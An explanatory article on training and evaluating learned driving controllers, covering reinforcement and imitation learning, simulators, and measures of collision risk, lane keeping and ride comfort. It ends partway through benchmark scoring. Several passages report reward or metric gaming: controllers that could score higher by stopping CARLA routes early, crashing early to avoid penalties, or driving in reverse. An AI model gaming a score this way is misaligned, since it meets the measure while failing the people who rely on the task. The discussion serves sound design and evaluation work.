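# Safety, smoothness and efficiency in learned driving controllers

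## What is a learned driving controller, and how is it trained?

A learned driving controller is a neural network that turns what a car senses into a driving command, such as an acceleration, a steering movement or a short path to follow. Instead of writing driving rules by hand, engineers choose a measure of good driving and have a computer adjust the network's parameters until it does well on that measure. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recordings of human drivers. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator. It receives a number called the reward after each time step, and its parameters are adjusted to maximize the total reward over a whole drive.

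Learned driving controllers range from cruise controls that set only the car's speed to the software of driverless robotaxis. Designers want them to avoid collisions, stay in their lane, give a comfortable ride, and waste neither time nor fuel. Whether these aims conflict depends heavily on how the controller is trained.

### One control step

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for it that acts ten times a second. At each step the controller observes its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the closing speed $c$, which is its own speed minus the leader's. Its action is an acceleration $a$ between −3 and 3 m/s². The simulator then works out the situation a tenth of a second later:

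$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad c' = v' - v'_{\text{lead}}, \qquad s' = s - \frac{c + c'}{2}\,\Delta t$$

Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 m behind a leader that holds a steady 18 m/s, and the controller brakes at 1 m/s². In the new state, one step later, the car is doing 19.9 m/s, the closing speed has dropped from 2 to 1.9 m/s, and the gap has shrunk to 29.8 m. Before the next step begins, the simulator also computes a reward, which in this design combines time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), time headway (how many seconds the car is behind its leader) and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

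A controller, also called a policy, is a function from observations to actions. Some policies always give the same action for the same observation. Others assign probabilities to a range of actions, which lets the controller try different actions during training. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026), a driving system whose policy learned without human demonstrations, samples actions according to these probabilities in training and uses the most probable action in tests.

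The return is the sum of the rewards over one drive, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how fast the weight of a future reward falls with each time step. Zhu and colleagues used 0.99 at ten steps a second, so a reward ten seconds ahead has a weight of 0.37, and one a minute ahead has a weight of about 0.002. *DriveZero* uses the same discount factor but only five steps a second, so its weight takes twice as long, twenty seconds, to fall to 0.37.

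An episode is one drive. For Zhu and colleagues, each episode was one of 1,341 stretches of car-following, all longer than 15 seconds, from recordings of a California freeway. An episode ends when time runs out or when some event ends it. In *DriveZero*, a serious safety failure ends the episode, but reaching the goal does not. The controller receives no reward after an episode ends, so a crash that ends it forfeits all later rewards if ordinary steps bring positive ones. But if ordinary steps bring mostly penalties, crashing early avoids later penalties and can give a higher return than driving on, unless the crash itself carries a large enough penalty.

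### DQN, DDPG and PPO

Most experiments on this subject use one of three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the expected return from taking each available action and then driving as well as possible, and the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. This works for a short list of actions, such as brake, hold and accelerate, but not for a continuous range of accelerations.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) avoids this problem by using two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor outputs an acceleration, and the critic estimates the return that will follow. Training shifts the actor towards accelerations for which the critic estimates a higher return. Zhu and colleagues used DDPG with very small networks, each with one hidden layer of 30 neurons.

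Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of actions that led to higher returns than expected, and keeps each change to the policy small so that training stays stable. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train cruise controllers for a 100-car highway test. *DriveZero* also uses it. The choice of algorithm affects how reliably training finds a policy with a high return, but not which driving earns a high return.

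### Copying people, and why it is not enough

Imitation learning needs no reward. Given recorded observations $o_i$ and what the human driver did in each, $y_i$, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the policy's output $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ as close as possible to the human's:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $L$ measures the mismatch. The method is stable, and human conventions come along with the data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey, describe two weaknesses. Small errors compound: a car that drifts slightly from the lane centre reaches positions that the recordings hardly contain, because the human drivers rarely drifted, and its next error may be larger. And closeness to a human path is a crude measure. Two paths can lie equally far from the recorded one while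 one of them involves needless hard braking.

Human drivers are also not always worth copying. In dense traffic, they help create the stop-and-go waves that Jang and colleagues wanted to remove, so the researchers' project tried an imitation controller that copied a hand-designed strategy instead. Over ten simulated scenarios, the controller cut energy use by 14.5 per cent on average. The strategy it copied cut energy use by 16.6 per cent, but needed live data about traffic further down the road.

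Reinforcement learning lets the controller learn from the consequences of its own mistakes, but it depends on a reward that includes everything important. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a controller rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They tested a combination of reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Their reward was +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They added a penalty for acting differently from a small network trained to imitate human drivers.

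When that penalty was based on 30 minutes of human driving, the controller's at-fault collision rate in traffic replayed from human recordings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. An imitation model with 52 days of human data had a rate of 1.6 per cent. With the penalty, however, the share of the controller's drives that left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

Many current systems follow the order that Yang and colleagues describe, training a controller first by imitation and then refining it with reinforcement learning. Imitation produces a competent starting point with little effort. Reinforcement learning then teaches the controller to recover from errors and improves qualities, such as comfort, that a point-by-point comparison with a human driver misses. This order is not required, and *DriveZero* uses human recordings only for the scenes and the destinations.

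### Simulated traffic

The plainest reason to train in simulation is that learning by trial and error involves crashing. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that real roads offer the best realism but are unsafe for learning. Simulation also makes large amounts of practice possible. Cornelisse and colleagues trained on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

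A simulator also needs other cars. The simplest way to add them is to replay recordings, but recorded cars don't react to the controller. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, compares this to "stepping into a video replay". If the controller brakes earlier than the human driver did, a replayed car may hit the controlled car from behind, which is why Cornelisse and colleagues counted at-fault collisions separately. *DriveZero* addresses a related problem with recorded cars that enter the scene late. It adds one only if the controlled car is within 5 m of where the human driver was, because otherwise the recorded car could appear on top of the controlled car.

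A common alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how a driver accelerates behind another car:

$$a_{\text{IDM}} = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,c}{2\sqrt{a_{\max} b}}\right)$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, $T$ the headway the driver wants, $s_0$ the gap at a standstill, $a_{\max}$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking. The exponent $\delta$ controls how acceleration decreases as speed approaches $v_0$. The driver's desired gap, $s^*$, grows with speed and with closing speed. Jang and colleagues set $v_0$ = 35 m/s, $T$ = 1.24 s, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a_{\max}$ = 1.3 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s² and $\delta$ = 4. For the car in the earlier example, 30 m behind a slower leader, the desired gap is 39 m, and the model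 brakes at about 1.06 m/s².

IDM cars react to the traffic around them, but more reliably than human drivers do. In continuous time they never collide, and Jang and colleagues note that collisions become possible only because the simulator runs in discrete steps and mixes different vehicles. Avoiding collisions among IDM cars therefore doesn't show that a controller can handle a distracted driver. The model can reproduce traffic waves if its parameters make each driver overreact slightly to the one ahead. For that reason, their simulator put a replayed recording at the front, the learned controller behind it, and a line of IDM cars behind that.

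In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the other cars. The Xiaomi team trains the version of its policy that it deploys on real roads with self-play, arguing that neither replayed nor rule-based traffic responds as real drivers do. Self-play brought *DriveZero* little benefit on nuPlan, a standard simulated test. The team thinks this is because nuPlan moves the surrounding cars with IDM, a rule-based driver model, so skill at more natural interaction doesn't improve the score.

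### From the simulator to the road

The simulation-to-road gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in its simulator and how it behaves in a real car. Part of the gap is mechanical, because the car in the equations above reaches any commanded acceleration at once, which no real car does. Perception also contributes. The policy that Xiaomi trained in simulation received the exact positions of surrounding vehicles, and a second network then learned to reproduce its driving from camera images. On one standard test, the no-collision score was 99.8 with exact positions and 99.0 with cameras, although the two networks also differ in other ways. Information from outside the car can also be out of date. The traffic-speed data that Jang and colleagues had for their highway arrived about three minutes late.

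The largest uncertainty is probably how other people will behave. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated cars cover about 680,000 km between infractions, meaning collisions or departures from the road. All the cars were copies of one policy, driving on maps it had trained on, and the team warns that the figure does not carry over to unfamiliar drivers or maps. Some gaps between simulation and real driving are small. Jang and colleagues used a simulator to replay recordings from an earlier four-car road test and found close agreement, but only for speed control on a single highway.

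Developers are also making the simulators more realistic. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar (laser distance-sensing) data for events Waymo's fleet has never encountered. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces simulated traffic that has learned to react to the controlled car.

### Where reinforcement learning is in use

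The controller in Jang and colleagues' cars set only the speed, while a person steered and watched the road. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) also steers, but Tesla's *Article 39* explains that the standard scale of driving automation still classes it as Level 2 driver assistance, because the human driver is responsible for supervising it, whatever the software can do. Crash figures for supervised cars therefore reflect both the software and the driver, a backup that driverless cars lack.

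Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the clearest description of reinforcement learning in a driverless service. The company trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties, using feedback from a separate AI system, the Critic, which evaluates the driving. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

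Tesla stresses imitation of safe human driving when it describes its system in *Article 39*, but it announced an upgraded reinforcement learning stage in its June 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026). Tesla has also moved beyond driver assistance, and The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reports that the company has put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road in Austin for paying customers.

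NVIDIA refined its Alpamayo 2 Super model with reinforcement learning and offers it as a teacher for smaller models that fit in a car. The ride-hailing company Bolt plans to use Alpamayo software in at least 25,000 robotaxis, according to Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*. The plan starts with data collection in Madrid in 2027.

The companies reveal much less about what they reward. Waymo's 2025 account does not list its reward terms or their weights, and Tesla's release notes name the training stage without describing its reward. Even relatively open releases are incomplete. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA published the model weights of the earlier Alpamayo 1 but neither its 80,000 hours of training data nor its training recipe. Outsiders cannot look up how much delay one of these companies would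 accept to avoid a given risk of collision. Direct evidence on this trade-off comes mostly from research controllers with published rewards.

### Rewards, metrics and the meanings of efficiency

The reward used to train a controller can differ from the evaluation metrics used to judge it, so a controller can earn a high return and still do badly on a metric that its reward left out. Cornelisse and colleagues penalised every collision in training but reported at-fault collisions separately. They also reported how closely the driving resembled that of humans, which their +1/−1 reward did not include. Sometimes the difference is a practical necessity. Jang and colleagues cared about the fuel economy of all the traffic over a whole drive, but a single number at the end provides very little information for training, so their reward penalised fuel use at every step, as well as harsh acceleration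 and overlarge gaps.

"Efficiency" is also ambiguous, since it can mean progress along a route, travel time, the number of cars a road carries, or fuel use. Zhu and colleagues used it to mean road capacity, so their reward favoured a headway of about 1.3 seconds, because a road carries more cars when they are closely spaced. Jang and colleagues were concerned with fuel, and their acceleration controller learned to leave larger gaps than IDM drivers do, because a larger gap lets a car respond to a slowdown ahead without braking hard. At a given speed, a shorter gap leaves less time to react, so increasing road capacity this way raises the risk of a rear-end collision, while saving fuel with larger gaps lowers it.

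## How are collision avoidance, lane keeping and comfort measured?

Researchers usually test whether a finished controller hits anything, whether it stays in its lane, and how the ride would feel to a passenger. They can measure each of these in several ways, and which of two controllers ranks higher can depend on the measure and the test drives they choose.

### Collision rates

Collision rate can be measured per drive, as the share of test drives that include a collision, or per kilometre, as the number of collisions divided by the distance driven. Converting one into the other requires the length of the drives. A controller that crashes in 2 of 1,000 drives has a rate of 0.2 per cent per drive. That is one crash per 2,500 km if the drives are 5 km long, but one per 50 km if they are 100 m long.

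Simulated drives are often very short, so a low percentage of cars colliding can still mean frequent collisions. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train controllers on recorded traffic scenes of at most 9.1 seconds. With the simulator's standard controls, 0.48 per cent of the cars collided, so a car drove for at most 32 minutes, on average, between collisions.

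The collision rate also depends on what happens in the test drives. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) tested controllers that steer from camera images, in a simulator built from real recordings. The tests used 137 ordinary scenes and 20 hazard scenes, in which another vehicle approaches from the front or the side or stops in the way. Two of the controllers had the same network and training method but learned from different sets of simulated driving. The first collided in 35.8 per cent of ordinary scenes and 74.7 per cent of hazard scenes, and the second in 51.1 and 29.9 per cent. At these rates, the first controller would have fewer collisions overall only if hazards made up less than about a quarter of all drives.

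Small test sets also add uncertainty. The 35.8 per cent corresponds to 49 collisions in 137 scenes, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

Some tests are deliberately hard. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) puts a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and automatic lane changes through 5,000 km of motorway traffic in which other drivers brake suddenly or cut in. It reports 625 collisions, or one every 8 km. For the same distance in ordinary traffic, it reports 59 collisions in the text but none in the results table. Tests like this find weaknesses quickly, but the collision rate is a poor guide to real roads because the researchers chose how often dangerous events would occur.

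### What a test without collisions proves

Suppose a controller has an unknown probability $p$ of crashing on any one drive. The probability that it completes $n$ drives without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

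The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean drives of 1 km each, the bound is 0.3 per cent per drive, which is compatible with one crash every 333 km. A single crash among the 1,000 drives would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent, or one crash every 211 km. A controller would need to drive about 3 million kilometres without a crash to rule out a rate above one crash per million kilometres.

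Even this bound holds only if the drives are independent and resemble the driving the controller will do later. If neither the controller nor the simulator has any randomness, a thousand runs of one scenario all give the same result and count as one drive. New software may also drive differently, so one version's clean record may not apply to the next.

### Time to collision, headway and required deceleration

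Since crashes are rare, researchers also measure how close a controller came to one. The usual measures need only the gap $s$, the car's own speed $v$ and the closing speed $c$:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{s}{c} \;\;(c>0), \qquad \text{time gap} = \frac{s}{v}, \qquad a_{\text{req}} = \frac{c^2}{2s}$$

Time to collision (TTC) assumes that both cars keep their present speeds. The time gap is how long the following car needs to cover the space in front of it. Required deceleration, $a_{\text{req}}$, is the steady braking that would just avoid contact if the leader kept its speed. The three can give very different impressions of the same moment:

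| Situation | TTC | Time gap | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 30 m behind a car doing 18 m/s | 15 s | 1.5 s | 0.07 m/s² |
| 30 m/s, 10 m behind a car doing 30 m/s | infinite | 0.33 s | 0 |
| 30 m/s, 60 m behind a stationary car | 2 s | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² |

The main weakness of TTC, shown in the second row, is that it is infinite whenever both cars travel at the same speed, because the closing speed is zero whether the gap is 100 m or 1 m. Yet the situation in that row is dangerous. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower starts braking equally hard one second later, the gap has by then shrunk to 7 m and the closing speed is 6 m/s, so TTC has dropped from infinite to about 1.2 seconds. Since both cars now slow at the same rate, the closing speed stays at 6 m/s, and they collide about 1.2 seconds later.

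There is no agreed danger threshold for TTC. Zhu and colleagues found values from 1.5 to 5 seconds in earlier research, and set their own limit at 7 seconds because 10 per cent of the TTC values in their freeway recordings were lower. To evaluate their controller, they took the lowest TTC in each stretch of car-following and counted the stretch as dangerous if that value was under 5 seconds. By this measure, 8 per cent of stretches were dangerous for the controller and 35 per cent for the human drivers. These percentages are not comparable with the share of time spent below a threshold, since a stretch counts as dangerous even if TTC is low for only a tenth of a second.

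Time headway does better in the second row of the table. If both cars can brake equally hard, the follower needs a time gap at least as long as its reaction time. At 30 m/s, a one-second reaction time requires a gap of 30 m. Formal safe-distance rules extend this reasoning to cars with different speeds and brakes. Human drivers are advised to leave longer gaps. Zhu and colleagues report that several American driver training programmes recommend at least 2 seconds, while Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9. Swedish police fine drivers below 1 second.

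Many drivers follow more closely than this. The distribution that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their recordings puts about 73 per cent of freeway headways under 2 seconds and about 11 per cent under 0.9 seconds.

The international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018). It allows no time-gap setting below 0.8 seconds and requires at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds at speeds above 8 m/s. These figures refer to the clear space between the cars. Headway in the strict sense also includes the length of the leading car, because it runs from when the leader's front passes a point to when the follower's front does. At 30 m/s, a 4.5 m car adds 0.15 seconds, which matters when the thresholds are only a few tenths of a second apart.

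Headway has the opposite weakness to TTC, because it does not account for closing speed. In the third row of the table, the car satisfies the two-second rule but is about to hit a stationary vehicle. *Stress Testing Method* puts comfortable braking at up to 3.5 m/s² and emergency braking at up to 8.5 m/s², so the required deceleration of 7.5 m/s² in the table is still possible. But if the driver or controller takes half a second to react, only 45 m remain, and the required deceleration rises to 10 m/s².

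Required deceleration also distinguishes between situations with the same TTC. Combining the two formulas gives $a_{\text{req}} = c/(2\,\text{TTC})$. At a TTC of 3 seconds, a closing speed of 2 m/s requires braking at only 0.33 m/s², while a closing speed of 20 m/s requires 3.3 m/s². However, when the speeds are equal, the basic formula gives zero and TTC is infinite. If the leader is already braking, the required deceleration increases by the leader's deceleration, as long as neither car stops before their speeds match.

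TTC and required deceleration describe cars travelling in line. Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, propose a measure that also works at intersections. They draw an ellipse around each vehicle and calculate how far the ellipses overlap, or how far apart they are if they don't. The ellipse's half-length is half the car's length plus its speed multiplied by a TTC threshold. For a 4.5 m car at 10 m/s and a threshold of 2 seconds, that is about 22 m. Because the ellipse depends on the car's own speed, a small gap registers as dangerous even when both cars travel equally fast. The result still depends on the chosen threshold, and the ellipse does not shrink when the car ahead is pulling away.

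### Lane keeping

The basic measures of lane keeping are lateral offset, the distance between the car's centre and the centre of the lane, and heading error, the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. Heading error matters because it determines how quickly the offset changes. On a straight road:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = v \sin\psi$$

where $e$ is the offset and $\psi$ the heading error. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side when it is centred. At 30 m/s, a heading error of one degree moves it sideways at 0.52 m/s, so it reaches the line in about 1.5 seconds. At 10 m/s it would take 4.6 seconds. A heading error that is harmless in town can therefore require a quick correction on a motorway.

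Researchers often average a car's offset from the lane centre over a drive, which can hide brief but serious deviations. A car that is 5 cm off centre for 99 per cent of a drive and 1 m off for the rest has an average offset of only 6 cm, even though it crossed the line. The middle of the lane is also not always the right place to be. A controller that moves over to give a cyclist more room will have a larger offset than one that doesn't.

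Counting failures avoids the averaging problem. A lane departure is an unintended crossing of a lane line, and the off-road rate is the share of drives in which the car leaves the drivable surface. The off-road rate is easier to compute because nobody has to judge whether a lane change was intended, but it doesn't count cases where the car drifts into the oncoming lane and stays on the road.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues used the off-road rate to compare ways of steering. They trained each controller for 2 billion simulated steps on 80,000 scenes from Waymo's public recordings, and repeated the training three times. The reward had simple terms for collisions, leaving the road and reaching a goal. They tested the controllers on 10,000 new scenes, with each controller driving all the cars in a scene at once.

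The researchers wanted to know what would happen if the simulator refused any command that exceeded limits on acceleration and jerk. The difficulty is that the range of acceptable steering shrinks rapidly with speed. For a car with wheelbase $L$ and steering angle $\delta$, lateral acceleration is approximately

$$a_{\text{lat}} = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{L}$$

With a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a lateral acceleration limit of 1 m/s², the front wheels can turn by 1.6 degrees at 10 m/s, but by only 0.18 degrees at 30 m/s. The standard controller chooses from 13 fixed steering commands, combined with seven accelerations. At high speed, most of the 13 exceed the limit. If the simulator cuts each of these back to the nearest permitted value, many become identical and the controller can no longer steer finely. The researchers instead propose spreading all 13 commands across the permitted range at every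 step.

They also tested a controller that chooses jerk instead of acceleration and steering. The off-road rates, in per cent, were:

| Limits on acceleration and jerk | Fixed commands, cut back where necessary | Commands spread across the permitted range | Jerk commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | not applicable | 0.53 |
| Extremes of human driving | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Normal driving | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

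Spreading out the commands helped a little, but the limits mattered more than how the simulator enforced them. These rates measure how often cars left the road within nine seconds, but not how well they stayed centred in their lanes.

Testers can measure how far a real car travels between interventions by its safety driver. In 2018, the British company Wayve used this distance as the reward in an early demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real road. A car with a single camera learned to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road after a handful of training drives. The measure is simple and needs no map. But it depends on the safety driver as well as the controller, because a nervous driver intervenes sooner, and an intervention doesn't prove that the car would have left its lane.

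### Acceleration and jerk

Engineers calculate comfort from the motion of the car. With a time step $\Delta t$, the usual quantities are

$$a_{\text{lon}} = \frac{v' - v}{\Delta t}, \qquad a_{\text{lat}} = \frac{v^2}{R}, \qquad j = \frac{a' - a}{\Delta t}$$

where a prime marks the value one step later and $R$ is the radius of the curve. Longitudinal acceleration $a_{\text{lon}}$ presses passengers into their seats or pulls them forward, and lateral acceleration $a_{\text{lat}}$ pushes them sideways. A car taking a bend of 100 m radius at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, has a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². Slowing to 10 m/s halves it. Jerk, $j$, has a longitudinal and a lateral version too.

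Jerk values depend heavily on the time interval used to calculate them. If a car goes from steady speed to braking at 1 m/s² within a tenth of a second, its jerk is −10 m/s³ calculated over that tenth of a second, but −1 m/s³ calculated over a full second. In real cars, sensor noise also distorts the values. If an accelerometer's reading wobbles by 0.1 m/s² from one tenth of a second to the next, the calculated jerk is 1 m/s³ even when the ride is smooth. Researchers therefore filter the signal first, which may also remove real jolts.

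Results also depend on how a test summarises these quantities. Noguchi and Yamamoto report average jerk, which reveals some habits, such as swaying from side to side. The imitation controller VADv2 swayed this way and had an average lateral jerk of 0.28 m/s³, against 0.19 for a related controller, VAD. But isolated jolts have little effect on an average. Two jolts of 10 m/s³, each lasting a tenth of a second, raise the average over a 20-second drive by only 0.1 m/s³.

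Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead counted the share of time steps on which the car exceeded a limit. Their standard controllers, which had no limits to obey, exceeded even the extremes of human driving on more than a quarter of steps. The worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. This casts doubt on these controllers' low collision rates, since they achieved them partly by swerving and braking in ways no real passenger would accept.

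### Why comfort limits disagree

The limits in that experiment came from *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Bae, Moon and colleagues, 2020), which describes a passenger's preferences by five numbers: the highest acceptable forward acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, longitudinal jerk and lateral jerk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain that there are three profiles, each contained within the next. The strictest draws on public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance. The normal profile uses thresholds for seated people, and the aggressive one uses the extremes observed among human drivers.

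ISO's standard for adaptive cruise control sets stricter limits on braking and acceleration at higher speeds. *Stress Testing Method*, quoting an earlier standard that the 2018 edition absorbed with minor changes, gives the braking limit, averaged over two seconds, as 5 m/s² at speeds below 5 m/s and 3.5 m/s² above 20 m/s. The limit on how quickly braking may increase falls from 5 to 2.5 m/s³ as speed rises. For forward acceleration, *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives a limit that falls from 4 to 2 m/s². A draft fourth edition, which will replace the 2018 standard, is with ISO's members for comment.

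Limits for comfortable jerk can differ by a factor of ten. An industrial requirement in *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (2023) sets the limit at 10 m/s³. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) sets it at 1 m/s³ and classes anything above 2 m/s³ as unsafe.

The most detailed direct evidence comes from de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*. They put 23 people in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. Each person, with eyes closed, rated 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of up to 15 m/s³. Participants rated each push relative to a reference push set at 100, and afterwards matched their numbers to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible".

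For forward pushes, the upper limit of "excellent" was 0.28 m/s². The limit of "so-so", which the researchers suggest as a threshold for acceptable acceleration, was 1.23 m/s², and anything above 2.12 m/s² was "terrible". Thresholds were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pushes, which correspond to braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways ones. De Winkel and colleagues also summarise earlier work on trains and other public transport, which gives similar values for acceleration but not for jerk:

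| Source | Acceleration limit (m/s²) | Jerk limit (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control standard, below 5 m/s | 4 forward, 5 braking | 5 |
| Cruise control standard, above 20 m/s | 2 forward, 3.5 braking | 2.5 |
| Industrial cruise control requirement | 5 forward, 3.5 braking | 10 |
| Pedestrian warning study | none given | 1 comfortable, 2 acceptable |
| De Winkel and colleagues, "so-so" | 1.23 forward, 1.13 braking, 0.98 sideways | none given |
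| Public transport survey, 1976 | 1.08 to 1.47 | 2.94 |
| Swedish trains, 2000, 50 per cent threshold | 1.18 sideways | 0.60 sideways |

The jerk limits range from 0.6 to 10 m/s³, partly because studies filter their data differently. The Swedish train study set its limits where 20 per cent of passengers reported discomfort, and changing the filter lowered the acceleration limit from 0.84 to 0.52 m/s² and raised the jerk limit from 0.42 to 1.18 m/s³. The limits also serve different purposes. A cruise control standard sets the maximum a system is allowed, and de Winkel and colleagues note that ISO gives no empirical grounds for its values. The standard's braking limit at high speeds, 3.5 m/s², is well beyond what their participants called terrible.

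The evidence is mixed on whether people tolerate braking better than acceleration. The two car profiles from Bae and colleagues allow stronger braking than forward acceleration, but participants in the motion simulator found backward pushes slightly worse on average. Drivers may accept hard braking because they know why it is happening. The simulator participants had no warning, and several said the unpredictability was itself uncomfortable.

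On the seven-point scale, each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration raised discomfort by about 2.3 points, but each extra 1 m/s³ of jerk surprisingly lowered it by about 0.05. This is probably because, at a given peak acceleration, pushes with higher jerk were shorter. For a smooth, wave-shaped push with peak acceleration $A$ and duration $T$, peak jerk is $2\pi A/T$. At a peak acceleration of 1 m/s², a push with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³ therefore lasts 0.79 seconds, and one with 15 m/s³ lasts 0.42 seconds. Some participants found the shorter pushes too brief to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick. De Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that higher jerk adds to discomfort when duration stays the same.

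Acceleration is better supported than jerk as a measure of comfort in single manoeuvres, even though jerk is very common in research on driving controllers. An older ISO standard for vibration, which weights motion by its frequency, explained about 24 per cent of the variation in the typical participant's ratings, compared with 75 per cent for a model based mainly on peak acceleration and direction.

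None of these limits covers motion sickness, which comes from slow movements that continue for a long time. A car that sways gently for half an hour can make its passengers ill while staying within every limit in the table.

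## How do benchmarks combine safety, progress and comfort into one score?

Public benchmarks rank controllers by a single number, so they need a formula that weighs collisions against progress and comfort. Most formulas multiply some terms and take a weighted average of the others. A multiplied term scales the whole score, so if it is zero, the drive scores zero, however well the rest went. A poor result on an averaged term can lower the score by no more than that term's share of the points, and good results on other terms can partly make up for it.

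### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is an open-source simulator with three-dimensional towns, traffic and pedestrians. Controllers on its public leaderboard drive set routes with staged hazards. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current score for route $i$:

$$\text{driving score}_i = R_i P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here $R_i$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ the severity coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic adds at most 0.4 for each quarter of the route. The formula has no term for comfort or near misses.

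No infraction brings this score to zero. A car that hits one pedestrian and completes the route scores 50, while a car that stops safely after 40 per cent of the route scores 40. A very slow car that incurs the full speed penalty on all four quarters scores 38, even if it hits nothing.

Before March 2025, each infraction multiplied the score by a factor below 1. CARLA changed the formula because teams had found that they could score higher by ending a route early. Suppose a controller commits $\lambda$ infractions per route, evenly spread, and stops after a fraction $x$ of it. With a factor $p$ per infraction, the old score was roughly

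$$100\,x\,p^{\lambda x}, \quad \text{which is highest at} \quad x = \frac{1}{\lambda \ln(1/p)}$$

With ten infractions per route and a factor of 0.65, a controller got its best score, 8.5, by stopping 23 per cent of the way along the route. Driving to the end scored 1.3. Under the new formula, with a coefficient of 0.6, the same controller scores 9.7 if it stops there and 14.3 if it finishes.

Stopping early can still raise the expected score of a controller with no infractions. After 90 per cent of the route, for example, finishing lowers the expected score if the chance of hitting another vehicle on the remaining stretch is above 24 per cent. Stopping is also safer in that case.

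Bench2Drive, a test built on CARLA, uses 220 short routes because scores on long routes vary a lot from run to run. Besides the driving score, it reports a success rate, which is the share of routes that the controller completes in time and without an infraction. A route with a missed stop sign therefore counts as failed, just like a route with a pedestrian collision.

### The nuPlan closed-loop score

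nuPlan starts its simulations from recorded traffic in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe a score with four multiplied terms and four averaged ones:

$$\text{score} = \text{collision} \times \text{road} \times \text{direction} \times \text{moving} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{progress} + 4\,\text{speed limit} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{16}$$

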